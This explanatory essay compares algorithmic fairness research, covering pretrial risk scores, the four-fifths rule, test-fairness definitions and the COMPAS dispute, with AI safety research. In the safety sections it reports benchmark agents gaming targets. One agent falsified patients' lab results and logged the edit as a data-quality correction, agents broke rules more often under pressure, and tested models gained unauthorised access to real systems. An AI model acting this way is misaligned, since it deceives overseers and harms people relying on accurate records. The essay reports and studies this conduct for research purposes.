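# Algorithmic fairness research as a precedent for AI safety

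## Two research fields and one comparison

Algorithmic fairness research studies how automated decisions treat people and groups, and how to make that treatment just. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, above all catastrophic harm from capable systems that people misuse or that act against human intent. Both fields start from concerns that are hard to quantify, and both publish much of their work at machine-learning conferences, where quantitative results carry great weight. Critics of fairness research argue that the field lost much of its original concern as it turned justice into formulas. Its defenders answer that measurement exposed harms that would otherwise have stayed deniable. What AI safety can learn from this dispute depends on whether the same process is at work in both fields.

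The boundary between the two fields is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety should mean all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, which would include work on biased software as fully as work on runaway agents. They find that researchers often speak and act as if the term covered only catastrophic risks from future systems. They object to this narrower usage because the boundaries of a discipline affect who counts as an expert and whose concerns policymakers hear. They may well be right about how researchers should organise themselves, but the comparison still requires the narrower sense, because the broad one makes fairness research part of AI safety and leaves no second field to compare it with.

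### A pretrial score and an AI agent

In many US courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 past cases. Courts now run hundreds of thousands of assessments a year, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from APPR, a US project that helps courts use the tool. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, including age at arrest, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The factors carry points, and the totals convert into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. A local policy then matches the scores to recommended conditions of release, but the judge makes the final decision. Torres, Vaughn and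 Williams (2025) studied 330 cases in one New Jersey courtroom and found that departures from the recommendation were common.

The PSA is a simple predictive model, a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, checked its estimates against 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. The share of defendants who appeared in court fell from 90% in the lowest risk category for missing court to 48.5% in the highest. The share with no new criminal activity, meaning no new arrest or charge while awaiting trial, fell from 92% in the lowest category to about 60% in the highest. The scores are therefore informative, but they are a poor basis for certainty about any one defendant, since even in the highest category most had no new criminal activity.

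Fairness researchers study who bears a system's errors. They usually measure this with a fairness metric, a formula that scores how differently a system treats groups. One such metric is the gap in false positive rates, which is the difference between groups, such as Black and white defendants, in the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had rated high-risk. Severson and colleagues could not compare results by race because race and ethnicity data were missing for 64.6% of their sample, though an earlier study of one New Mexico county had found no significant racial difference in how well the scores predicted outcomes. Even with complete data, the metric would not address whether a forecast should affect a person's liberty at all or how a defendant can contest it, which are also questions about just treatment.

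The safety example is an AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as a file system and a command line so that it can carry out a long task with little supervision. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) puts such agents in simulated jobs with targets to meet. In one job, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. Its instructions limit recruitment to people who meet the medical criteria, but also require at least 50 invitations a day. The database holds 30 eligible patients and 25 whose lab result of 10.5 is just above the cut-off of 10.0. One agent overwrote those 25 results with lower values and logged the change as a data-quality correction, so that enough patients appeared eligible to fill the quota.

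Agents are more likely to break rules when they are under pressure to finish a task. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues built three tasks that no agent could complete without breaking a documented rule, such as freeing storage space when the only remaining files were under a legal hold. Across four models, prompts telling the agents to keep going until they finished raised the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3%. The worry extends beyond simulations. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

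The clinical-trial job is one of 40 scenarios in a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to reach the target and another that only makes the target attractive. Four language models rate each run for severity from 0 to 5, and a median rating of 3 or more counts as a violation. The 12 models tested had violation rates from zero to 62.8%. Li and colleagues write that these rates support comparisons between models on these scenarios, but do not estimate how often agents misbehave in actual use or certify any model as safe.

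### Proxies and construct validity

The court and the benchmark both rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about, which neither can observe directly. Pretrial scores are based on arrests because nobody has a record of the crimes themselves. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that this proxy doesn't account for false arrests or for crimes that lead to no arrest. They also warn that researchers and practitioners tend to confuse a concept with its measure. The vocabulary around the PSA shows how easily that happens. APPR calls the predicted outcome "new criminal arrest". Severson and colleagues call it "new criminal activity", define that as any new arrest or charge, and report its absence as a "public safety rate". All three terms describe the same kind of data, but "public safety rate" implies much more than "new criminal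 arrest".

Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree and needs several kinds of evidence. The first is reliability, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. They cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. But even a perfectly reliable measure can measure the wrong thing. Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, would probably agree with any other score that treats arrests as crimes.

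Their clearest example comes from health care. Hospitals used predictive models to pick patients for extra help with complex illness, and many of those models used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Black patients had cost the system less than white patients with the same needs, in part because they had worse access to care. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Even if the model predicted cost accurately, cost understated Black patients' needs.

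A fairness metric does not automatically catch this kind of failure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that comparing a model's performance across groups does not directly address whether the model predicts the intended concept. Suppose police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct. A pretrial score could then have equal error rates for both groups in predicting arrest but very unequal error rates in predicting crime.

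The same question applies to benchmarks for agents. Li and colleagues found that at least three of the four judges agreed 96.5% of the time on whether a run was a violation. This is good evidence of reliability, but agreement among judges can't establish validity, which depends on whether the 40 simulated office and hospital jobs capture what it would take to trust an agent.

### What a conference paper has to do

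Machine learning researchers build their careers largely on papers at a few annual conferences. NeurIPS (2026), one of the most prestigious, publishes its reviewing criteria. Reviewers consider whether a paper handles a difficult task better than previous work did, and whether it introduces new tasks, framings, metrics or methods. For the 2026 meeting, full papers were due by 6 May, and NeurIPS announced decisions on 24 September, less than five months later. A project that needs years of follow-up, such as a study of whether a county's release policy became more just, has to produce something publishable along the way.

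Papers that succeed in this system claim similar merits. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008–2009 and half from 2018–2019, and recorded every quality for which the papers claimed credit. Performance appeared in 96%, quantitative evidence in 85% and novelty in 77%. Only 15% gave any justification connecting the project to a need in society, and none mentioned justice. Highly cited papers show what the field admires, which may differ from what its average member does. The sample also ends in 2019, and NeurIPS now has separate categories for work inspired by a practical use, for negative results and for bold concepts, though it expects high originality from the last two.

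Such rewards may be self-reinforcing. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a loop in which emphasis on performance measures steers later research towards performance and away from other pursuits. Average output per researcher does not seem to have risen much, despite the popular claim that researchers now publish too fast for depth. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) divided the credit for each computer science paper equally among its authors and tracked the totals from 2010 to 2025. Growth in the number of authors accounted for nearly all the growth in papers, and average output per author hardly changed. Authors who stayed in the field did publish more, though the increase was uneven, while less productive newcomers held the average down. If conferences narrow a subject, then, the cause is more likely to be what reviewers reward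 than a general increase in the pace of publishing.

### Four things absorption can mean

Mainstream absorption occurs when ordinary machine-learning conferences, university departments and companies take up a concern. People who welcome it and people who deplore it are often talking about different effects, and evidence for one effect is rarely evidence for another.

The most obvious effect is more people and money. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword, then filtered the results with a language model. They found 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics (which includes fairness and much else) and 609 that mixed the two, together about 6% of the total. The count measures attention and would be the same even if none of the papers were useful.

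Absorption can also improve methods, through larger datasets, sharper statistics, and experiments that other groups can repeat. It can narrow the question too, when researchers keep only the parts of a concern that fit the available methods. Both can easily happen at once, so a field may get much better at estimating gaps in error rates while it stops discussing whether courts should use the score.

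Capture is different because it requires a party with a stake in the answer. A company that sells a risk score, or trains the agent under test, has an interest in which measure counts as adequate. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of highly cited papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–2009 to 55% in 2018–2019. This shows that companies had an opportunity to influence research, but showing capture would require evidence that their interest changed something, for example that a company promoted a measure on which its product does well or dropped one on which it does badly. A question can also narrow without any company's involvement, simply because academics prefer problems they can finish.

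### What would make the precedent informative

Fairness research can help predict what will happen in AI safety only if the mechanism that produced an outcome in fairness also operates in safety. The two fields have much in common, including metrics, company teams, critics who complain of window-dressing, and laws that mention them. These similarities are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because different causes can produce the same features. Using fairness as a precedent therefore requires identifying the mechanism there, checking that each of its parts is present in AI safety, and looking for anything in AI safety that would interrupt it.

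The possibility is worth taking seriously from the start because researchers in the two fields submit papers to many of the same conferences, so some of their incentives are the same, not merely similar. The fields are also fairly separate socially. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined researchers on the same side, which makes it less likely that a common pattern would come from the same people carrying their habits across. But the separation is only partial. By the same keyword scores, 51% of authors with two or more papers had work that used vocabulary from both fields.

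The mechanism that critics of absorption have in mind has four steps:

1. People hold a broad concern, for instance that courts should not jail anyone unjustly, or that AI agents should not act against human intent.
2. Researchers adopt a measurable stand-in for it, such as a gap in false positive rates or a violation rate on a benchmark.
3. Reviewers, employers, funders and customers reward improvements in the stand-in.
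4. Work on whatever the stand-in leaves out dwindles, and people come to treat a better number as if it resolved the concern.

Most quantitative research involves a concern, a measure and rewards for improving the measure, and people rarely object to this. The argument therefore depends on showing that the original concern was lost and that the rewards caused the loss. This requires evidence that people once pursued the neglected questions, that they did so less after the rewards arrived, and that politics or a lack of funds does not explain the change equally well. Critics of fairness research called one version of the loss the "formalism trap", the failure to account for the full meaning of a social concept when a mathematical definition replaces it.

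AI safety researchers study a similar process in machines, called reward hacking. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines it as finding unintended strategies that maximise a metric without achieving the objective behind it. The agent that rewrote the lab results is a crude example. A research field can gradually reach a similar result without anyone cheating, through a long series of honest papers that each improve a legitimate metric.

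The rival hypothesis is that measurement gets people to act on concerns they would otherwise neglect. People can easily agree that an institution is unjust, or that a future machine may be dangerous, and then do nothing about it. A number gives engineers a problem to work on and outsiders a specific demand to make. Researchers at Anthropic make this case for safety on the company's Alignment Science Blog. They argue that once they can point to an agent altering records or hiding a code change, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. Explicit measures can also be corrected. Because the PSA's points are public, anyone can check its forecasts against what defendants went on to do, which is much harder with a judge's unrecorded hunch. Jacobs and Wallach warn about proxies, but they recommend more measurement theory as the remedy, with assumptions stated and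 tested.

The health-care models fit both hypotheses. Hospitals used cost as a proxy for need, and the error harmed patients although nobody intended it, much as the four-step account predicts. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the error through measurement, by comparing patients' predicted costs with their actual health. To tell which account the case supports, we would also need to know whether developers replaced the proxy and whether the sicker patients then got the help.

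## Civil-rights law and the first numerical tests, 1964–1978

The dispute over measuring fairness is older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and Title VII applied the ban to employers. Many employers at the time used written hiring tests that Black applicants failed more often than white applicants. Lawyers had to decide whether such a test was discriminatory even if the employer marked everyone's answers the same way. Psychologists who designed tests took up the related question of what makes a test fair and tried to answer it with a formula.

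### Griggs v. Duke Power

The leading case was the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned a North Carolina power station with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before the Act took effect, Duke Power employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. In 1965 the company dropped that policy but began to require a high-school diploma for transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require new employees to pass two aptitude tests for jobs outside Labor. It soon allowed existing employees without a diploma to qualify for a transfer by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

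These rules excluded far more Black workers than white workers. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

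The appeals court ruled for the company because it found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer whose requirement shuts out Black workers must show that the requirement is related to job performance. Duke Power had never studied whether its diploma rule was, and white employees hired before the rule were doing the same jobs well without a diploma. The Court accepted that the company had shown some goodwill by paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school, but ruled that good intentions were no defence.

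The ruling did not oblige anyone to hire less qualified people, and Burger wrote that Congress had banned preferences for any group, minority or majority. Employers could go on testing, provided that their tests measured "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". In effect, the Court demanded evidence of validity. The company had to show that a diploma was a good proxy for the ability to do skilled work in a power station. The Court set no threshold for how large a disparity had to be, and it hardly needed one in this case because the gaps in diplomas and test passes, reported in a footnote, were so wide.

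### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies wanted a threshold to help them choose which of many employers to investigate. By the end of 1976 they were working from two conflicting sets of guidelines. Four agencies agreed on a single set in 1978 and published it with an explanatory overview as the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Its best-known provision is the four-fifths rule, which also appears in the Labor Department's section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). An investigator calculates the share of each group's applicants who were hired, then divides each share by the highest one. Agencies generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for the disparity that starts a disparate-impact case.

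Suppose an employer hires 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. The ratio of the two selection rates is 40% to 60%, or 0.67, which is below 0.8. If the employer had picked 100 of the 200 applicants at random, a gap at least this large in either direction would have occurred less than once in a hundred times, so asking for an explanation is reasonable.

Now suppose that five people from each group apply for five jobs. The most even result possible is three hires from one group and two from the other, which gives rates of 60% and 40% and the same ratio of 0.67. The employer fails the rule however fairly it chooses. With very large numbers, the rule can err in the other direction. An employer that hires 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 4,200 of 10,000 from another has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, although chance is not a credible explanation for a gap of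 800 hires. The Guidelines allow agencies to disregard a large gap that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and to act on a smaller gap that is both statistically and practically significant.

The ratio also depends on who applies. If the employer in the first example recruits harder in the second group, it might attract 200 applicants and hire 60 of them. More people from that group now have jobs, but their selection rate has fallen from 40% to 30% and the ratio from 0.67 to 0.5. An employer with a reputation for turning a group away can have a higher ratio, because only the group's strongest candidates apply and most of them are hired. The EEOC and its partner agencies warned about both distortions. They called the rule a "rule of thumb" and wrote that it was not a legal definition of discrimination.

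### The procedure around the number

A ratio below 0.8 does not decide a discrimination case by itself. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the first step of a three-step legal doctrine. After evidence of a disparity, the employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person bringing the claim can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have excluded fewer people. Two employers with the same ratio can therefore get opposite verdicts if only one has studied whether its test is job-related.

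Most of the Guidelines' text concerns the second step, which employers usually complete by validating the test in one of three ways. They can show a statistical relationship between scores and later job performance. They can show that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. Or they can identify a trait that the job depends on, such as leadership, and show that the test measures it. The agencies did not let employers justify a test of something as abstract as "judgment" by claiming that it sampled the work. They also expected stronger evidence from an employer that ranked applicants by score than from one that only screened out the unqualified, since ranking usually excludes more people from the disadvantaged group. And they wanted employers to look for less exclusionary alternatives as part of the validation study, before any lawsuit.

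Employers could still satisfy the ratio without justifying the test. Suppose 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants pass an irrelevant written test. If the employer then hires Black applicants who passed at twice the rate of white applicants who passed, the overall hiring rates are equal, but the Black applicants who failed have still lost their chance of a job to a meaningless test. The agencies decided generally not to spend resources on employers with a good "bottom line" of this kind, though a rejected applicant could still go to court. They presented this as a choice about enforcement and left the underlying legal question open, but it gave employers who were mainly worried about a federal investigation a practical reason to watch their overall hiring rates.

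A current attack on the Guidelines centres on this incentive. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives the US government legal advice, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department, which includes the office, argued that the Guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination by exposing them to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring advised employers in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims.

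The argument about pressure on employers has some basis in the 1978 text, which told them that they could usually avoid the validation requirements by using procedures without adverse impact. Hiring to the ratio may well be cheaper than a validation study, but that incentive alone does not establish how many employers did so. At least one public body clearly did adjust scores by group. In 1981 the US Employment Service began to rank test-takers by percentile within their own ethnic group, a practice Congress banned in 1991.

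### Three definitions of a fair test

While lawyers were building this procedure, psychologists were trying to define what makes a test fair. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) gave the first influential definition. Suppose a college predicts students' grades from their scores on the SAT, an admissions test, using a single line fitted to everyone's results. Cleary called the test biased if the predictions were consistently too high or too low for members of some group. She applied this definition to three racially integrated colleges and found no significant difference between Black and white students at two of them.

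The fullest history of this literature for machine-learning researchers is *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018). It reports that Cleary found little evidence of bias overall. Later and larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, which by Cleary's definition was an error in their favour. But the definition assumes that grades are accurate, and Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the SAT could be biased and the grades even more biased. Pretrial scores that predict arrests also rely on an outcome that may be biased.

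In 1971 Thorndike objected to this reliance on a perfect measure, and to the consequences of Cleary's definition when groups differ in average performance. He proposed that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. Two years later Cole proposed a third standard, under which people who would succeed have the same chance of selection regardless of group.

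An example shows how these standards conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups take a test that sorts them into high and low scorers. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would do the job well. Group A has 60 high scorers and Group B has 30, and the employer hires all the high scorers. Including those not hired, 56 people in Group A and 38 in Group B would have done the job well.

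| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of high scorers and of low scorers (Cleary) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| People hired per person who would succeed (Thorndike) | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| Chance of being hired for those who would succeed (Cole) | 86% | 63% |
| Share of applicants hired (four-fifths rule) | 60% | 30% |

The test is fair by Cleary's standard and unfair by the other two. To satisfy Thorndike's standard, the employer would have to hire about 41 people from Group B, including 11 low scorers, while rejecting 40 people from Group A with the same scores and prospects. The ratio of selection rates is 0.5, so the employer would also fail the four-fifths rule. In a legal case, however, it could offer the figures in the first row as evidence that the test is job-related, and the parties would then argue about alternatives.

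Darlington showed in 1971 that the conflict is general. He restated the definitions as correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1. Write *g* for the correlation between group membership and job performance, and *v* for the correlation between test score and performance. For normally distributed scores, each definition fixes how strongly a fair test may correlate with group membership:

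- Cleary's definition gives *g* divided by *v*.
- Thorndike's gives *g*.
- A third, close to Cole's, gives *g* multiplied by *v*. Under this one, group membership has no further connection with the score once performance is taken into account.
- A fourth allows no correlation at all.

If *g* is 0.2 and *v* is 0.5, the four answers are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if performance is unrelated to group. Oddly, under Cleary's formula a less accurate test may correlate more strongly with group membership and still count as fair. When *v* is below 0.2 in this example, the formula requires a correlation greater than 1, so no test can satisfy it. Thorndike's answer always falls between Cleary's and the third, but Darlington doubted that choosing a middle value would help, since "a compromise may end up satisfying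 nobody".

### Why the search for a definition stopped

The entire March 1976 issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement* was about fairness, and its long lead article, by Petersen and Novick, added further criteria. By then the literature contained close equivalents of several formulas that machine-learning researchers would publish four decades later. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately afterwards. In 2001 Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing" because they had not included a statistic that could show unambiguously whether a test was fair.

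The mathematics showed that someone had to choose between definitions of fairness, but it gave no basis for the choice. Several of the psychologists recognised this. Thorndike wrote in 1974 that judgments of fair use depend on a person's values, and Linn wrote in 1976 that the models contained implicit values that needed open discussion. Darlington had already suggested including the value judgment in the formula, as a number for how much weight an institution gives to group membership. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace parity between groups with an explicit calculation of social benefit. These proposals made the choice more explicit, but people who disagreed about compensating for past disadvantage would also disagree about the weights.

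Courts could keep ruling on cases despite the same disagreement, because a judge only had to decide whether one employer had justified one test. The psychologists wanted a standard for every use of a test, which required a general agreement that the country lacked. The legal procedure did not resolve the social dispute either, as the events of 2026 show. Unlike the formulas, though, it gave excluded workers a way to demand reasons from an employer.

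Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, is harsher about this period, arguing that the search for unambiguous measures depoliticised fairness and hid the researchers' own values. The statements by Thorndike and Linn count against the charge of hiding values, at least for the leading figures. That charge fits the insurance industry better. When civil-rights and feminist activists challenged the use of risk classes to set premiums, insurers promoted "actuarial fairness" as technical and apolitical in order to avoid regulation, according to research by Ochigame that Weinberg summarises. The industry in effect captured the debate, which shifted from whether insurers should sort people in this way at all to whether the predictions were accurate.

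The evidence for displacement is weaker in testing. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests in 1969. None of the formulas could express that demand, since all of them presuppose that selection by score will continue. But the formulas do not seem to have ended such demands. The NAACP passed its own resolution for a moratorium on culturally biased tests in 1974, when the technical literature was near its height. The campaigns against "reverse discrimination" are an obvious political explanation for the later retreat from group-based remedies.

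The history of the research itself looks more like the narrowing that critics describe. From 1979 many test designers turned to differential item functioning, a method that checks one question at a time. A question passes if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Designers still use the method to find and remove faulty questions. It is much easier than studying whether a college or an employer selects people fairly, because designers usually measure ability by the total score on the same test and so need no outside data. But if every question understates one group's ability by the same amount, the total score understates it too, so no single question stands out and the method misses the bias.

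## Fairness becomes a set of formulas, 2008–2018

Computer scientists began publishing definitions of fairness about thirty years after the psychologists had stopped looking for one. By then banks, employers and insurers kept large records of past decisions and used software to find patterns in them, a practice called data mining. In 2008 Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini proposed "discrimination-aware data mining", which searches such records for rules that put a protected group at a disadvantage. Suppose a bank refused 20% of all loan applicants from one district but 60% of the Black applicants there. Adding race to the rule triples the refusal rate, which is a reason to investigate.

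A bank can't prevent discrimination just by deleting the column for race from its data, because a model can often infer race from other columns, such as the postcode. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, credit the 2008 paper with this point and call the duplicated information "redundant encodings". Because ignoring race doesn't guarantee fair decisions, researchers have to examine the decisions themselves, which requires a definition of fair results.

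The simplest definition is demographic parity, also called statistical parity, under which every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. Write D = 1 for a positive decision, such as a loan, and A for a person's group, 0 or 1. The expression P(D = 1 | A = 0) means the probability of a positive decision for someone in group 0. Demographic parity requires:

P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1)

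The formula leaves out everything about the people chosen, including whether they can repay the loan or do the job.

### Similar people, similar treatment

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) described how a firm could satisfy demographic parity and still act unfairly. An employer might deliberately pick unqualified members of a minority and later cite their failure as a reason to stop hiring from that group. Some firms apparently do a milder version of this, making sure they interview enough minority candidates but taking less care to invite the strongest ones.

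Their alternative compares individuals. Someone, perhaps a regulator or a civil-rights organisation, first sets a distance d(x, y) between every two people, from 0 if they are alike for the purpose of the decision to 1 if they are completely different. The decision-maker then gives each person a probability of a positive decision, M(x). For a yes-or-no decision, the fairness condition is:

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

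If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of seeing a bank's best offer, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. Within these limits, the bank may use a standard optimisation method to find the policy that best serves its own interests. The condition generalises differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the answers from a database reveal little about any one person in it, so some techniques from that field also apply here.

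The formula does not specify how to set the distances, and setting them requires most of the moral judgment. Dwork and colleagues called justifying the distances one of the most challenging parts of the framework and wanted them to be public and open to revision. They noted, for example, that a supporter of affirmative action might treat the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the majority, because unequal schooling had lowered the disadvantaged group's measured performance. An opponent would reject those distances, much as people in the 1970s would have disagreed about the weights in the psychologists' formulas.

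### A legal guideline becomes a definition

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, took their standard from employment law. They adopted the four-fifths rule from the 1978 hiring guidelines and wrote that a set of decisions has disparate impact if:

P(D = 1 | A = 0) / P(D = 1 | A = 1) ≤ 0.8

A precise definition of disparate impact made it possible to prove theorems about it. The paper's main idea is that if nobody can guess people's group from the other columns of a data set, no decision based on those columns can have disparate impact. It measures success at guessing by the error rate averaged over the two groups, which is 50% for a coin toss. The critical error rate is 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the minority that receives a positive decision, so it is 45% when β is 40%. If even the best guesser has a higher error rate than this,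 an auditor can certify the data without seeing the employer's algorithm. For data that fail, the paper gives a procedure that alters the columns until nobody can infer the group from them, while keeping as much of the other information as possible.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" and that their own formula left out business necessity and statistical significance. Later work sometimes dropped such caveats. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact, although the agencies that wrote it called it a rule of thumb. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to confusing the rule with the legal test. It points out that even to open a case, a claimant needs a suitable comparison population, a better statistical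 test than the ratio, and evidence of a causal link.

### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues had a different objection to demographic parity. Suppose 90% of one group and 70% of another would repay a loan. A bank that somehow knew exactly who would repay could not lend to precisely those people without violating parity. The authors wanted a definition that a perfect predictor would always satisfy, so they brought in the actual outcome, Y, with Y = 1 for someone who repays. Their main definition, equalized odds, requires:

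P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for both y = 0 and y = 1

Among people who would repay, every group then has the same chance of a loan, and the same is true among people who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for people who would repay. It is essentially the standard Cole proposed for tests in 1973.

A lender can meet either definition without rebuilding its model by setting a separate cut-off score for each group, sometimes with a random element for people near the cut-off. The lender must know each applicant's group and sometimes treat two people with the same score differently. Hardt and colleagues argue that this method also improves incentives, because poor predictions then harm the lender rather than the disadvantaged group, which gives the lender a reason to collect better data.

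Both definitions use only the decision, the group and the recorded outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and show that two situations can produce identical statistics even when one intuitively seems fair and the other unfair. An oblivious measure therefore can't always distinguish a legitimate reason for a decision from a disguised use of race. Like Cleary's definition of a fair test, it relies on the recorded outcome being accurate.

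These metrics also don't account for how much a decision helps or harms the person concerned. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, illustrate this with diabetes screening, which on one estimate benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. In survey data on 18,000 US adults, 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients exceeded that level. To screen the same share of each group, about 85%, doctors would have to lower the threshold to roughly 1% for white patients and raise it to roughly 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then have a test whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and some Asian patients would miss a test that would benefit them. Equalising the share of diabetics whom doctors fail to screen has a similar effect. Leaving race out of the model was no better, since nearly 14% of Asian patients would then have missed a useful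 test.

### The COMPAS dispute

Fairness metrics were still a specialist subject in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a risk score that Northpointe sold to US courts. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* contrasted a Black teenager rated high-risk, who had faced no new charges, with an older white man rated low-risk, who was serving eight years in prison for a later warehouse burglary.

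The statistical case is in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public-records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 and above as higher-risk, because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets. These are its results for people with two full years of records:

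| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders rated higher-risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders rated low-risk | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share of those rated higher-risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

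ProPublica objected to the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated higher-risk, while white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to be rated low-risk.

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. The company has since renamed itself Equivant, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* still attributes the finding of bias to statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that reoffends, which in these data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Northpointe's preferred standard was predictive parity. If D = 1 now stands for a higher-risk rating and Y = 1 for reoffending, it requires:

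P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 1)

COMPAS roughly met this standard, with 63% and 59%. It also did well on calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group, or P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) for every score s. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the data and found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended. A judge could therefore interpret a 7 the same way for both groups. Neither standard requires that people who will not reoffend be wrongly rated high risk at the same rate in each group.

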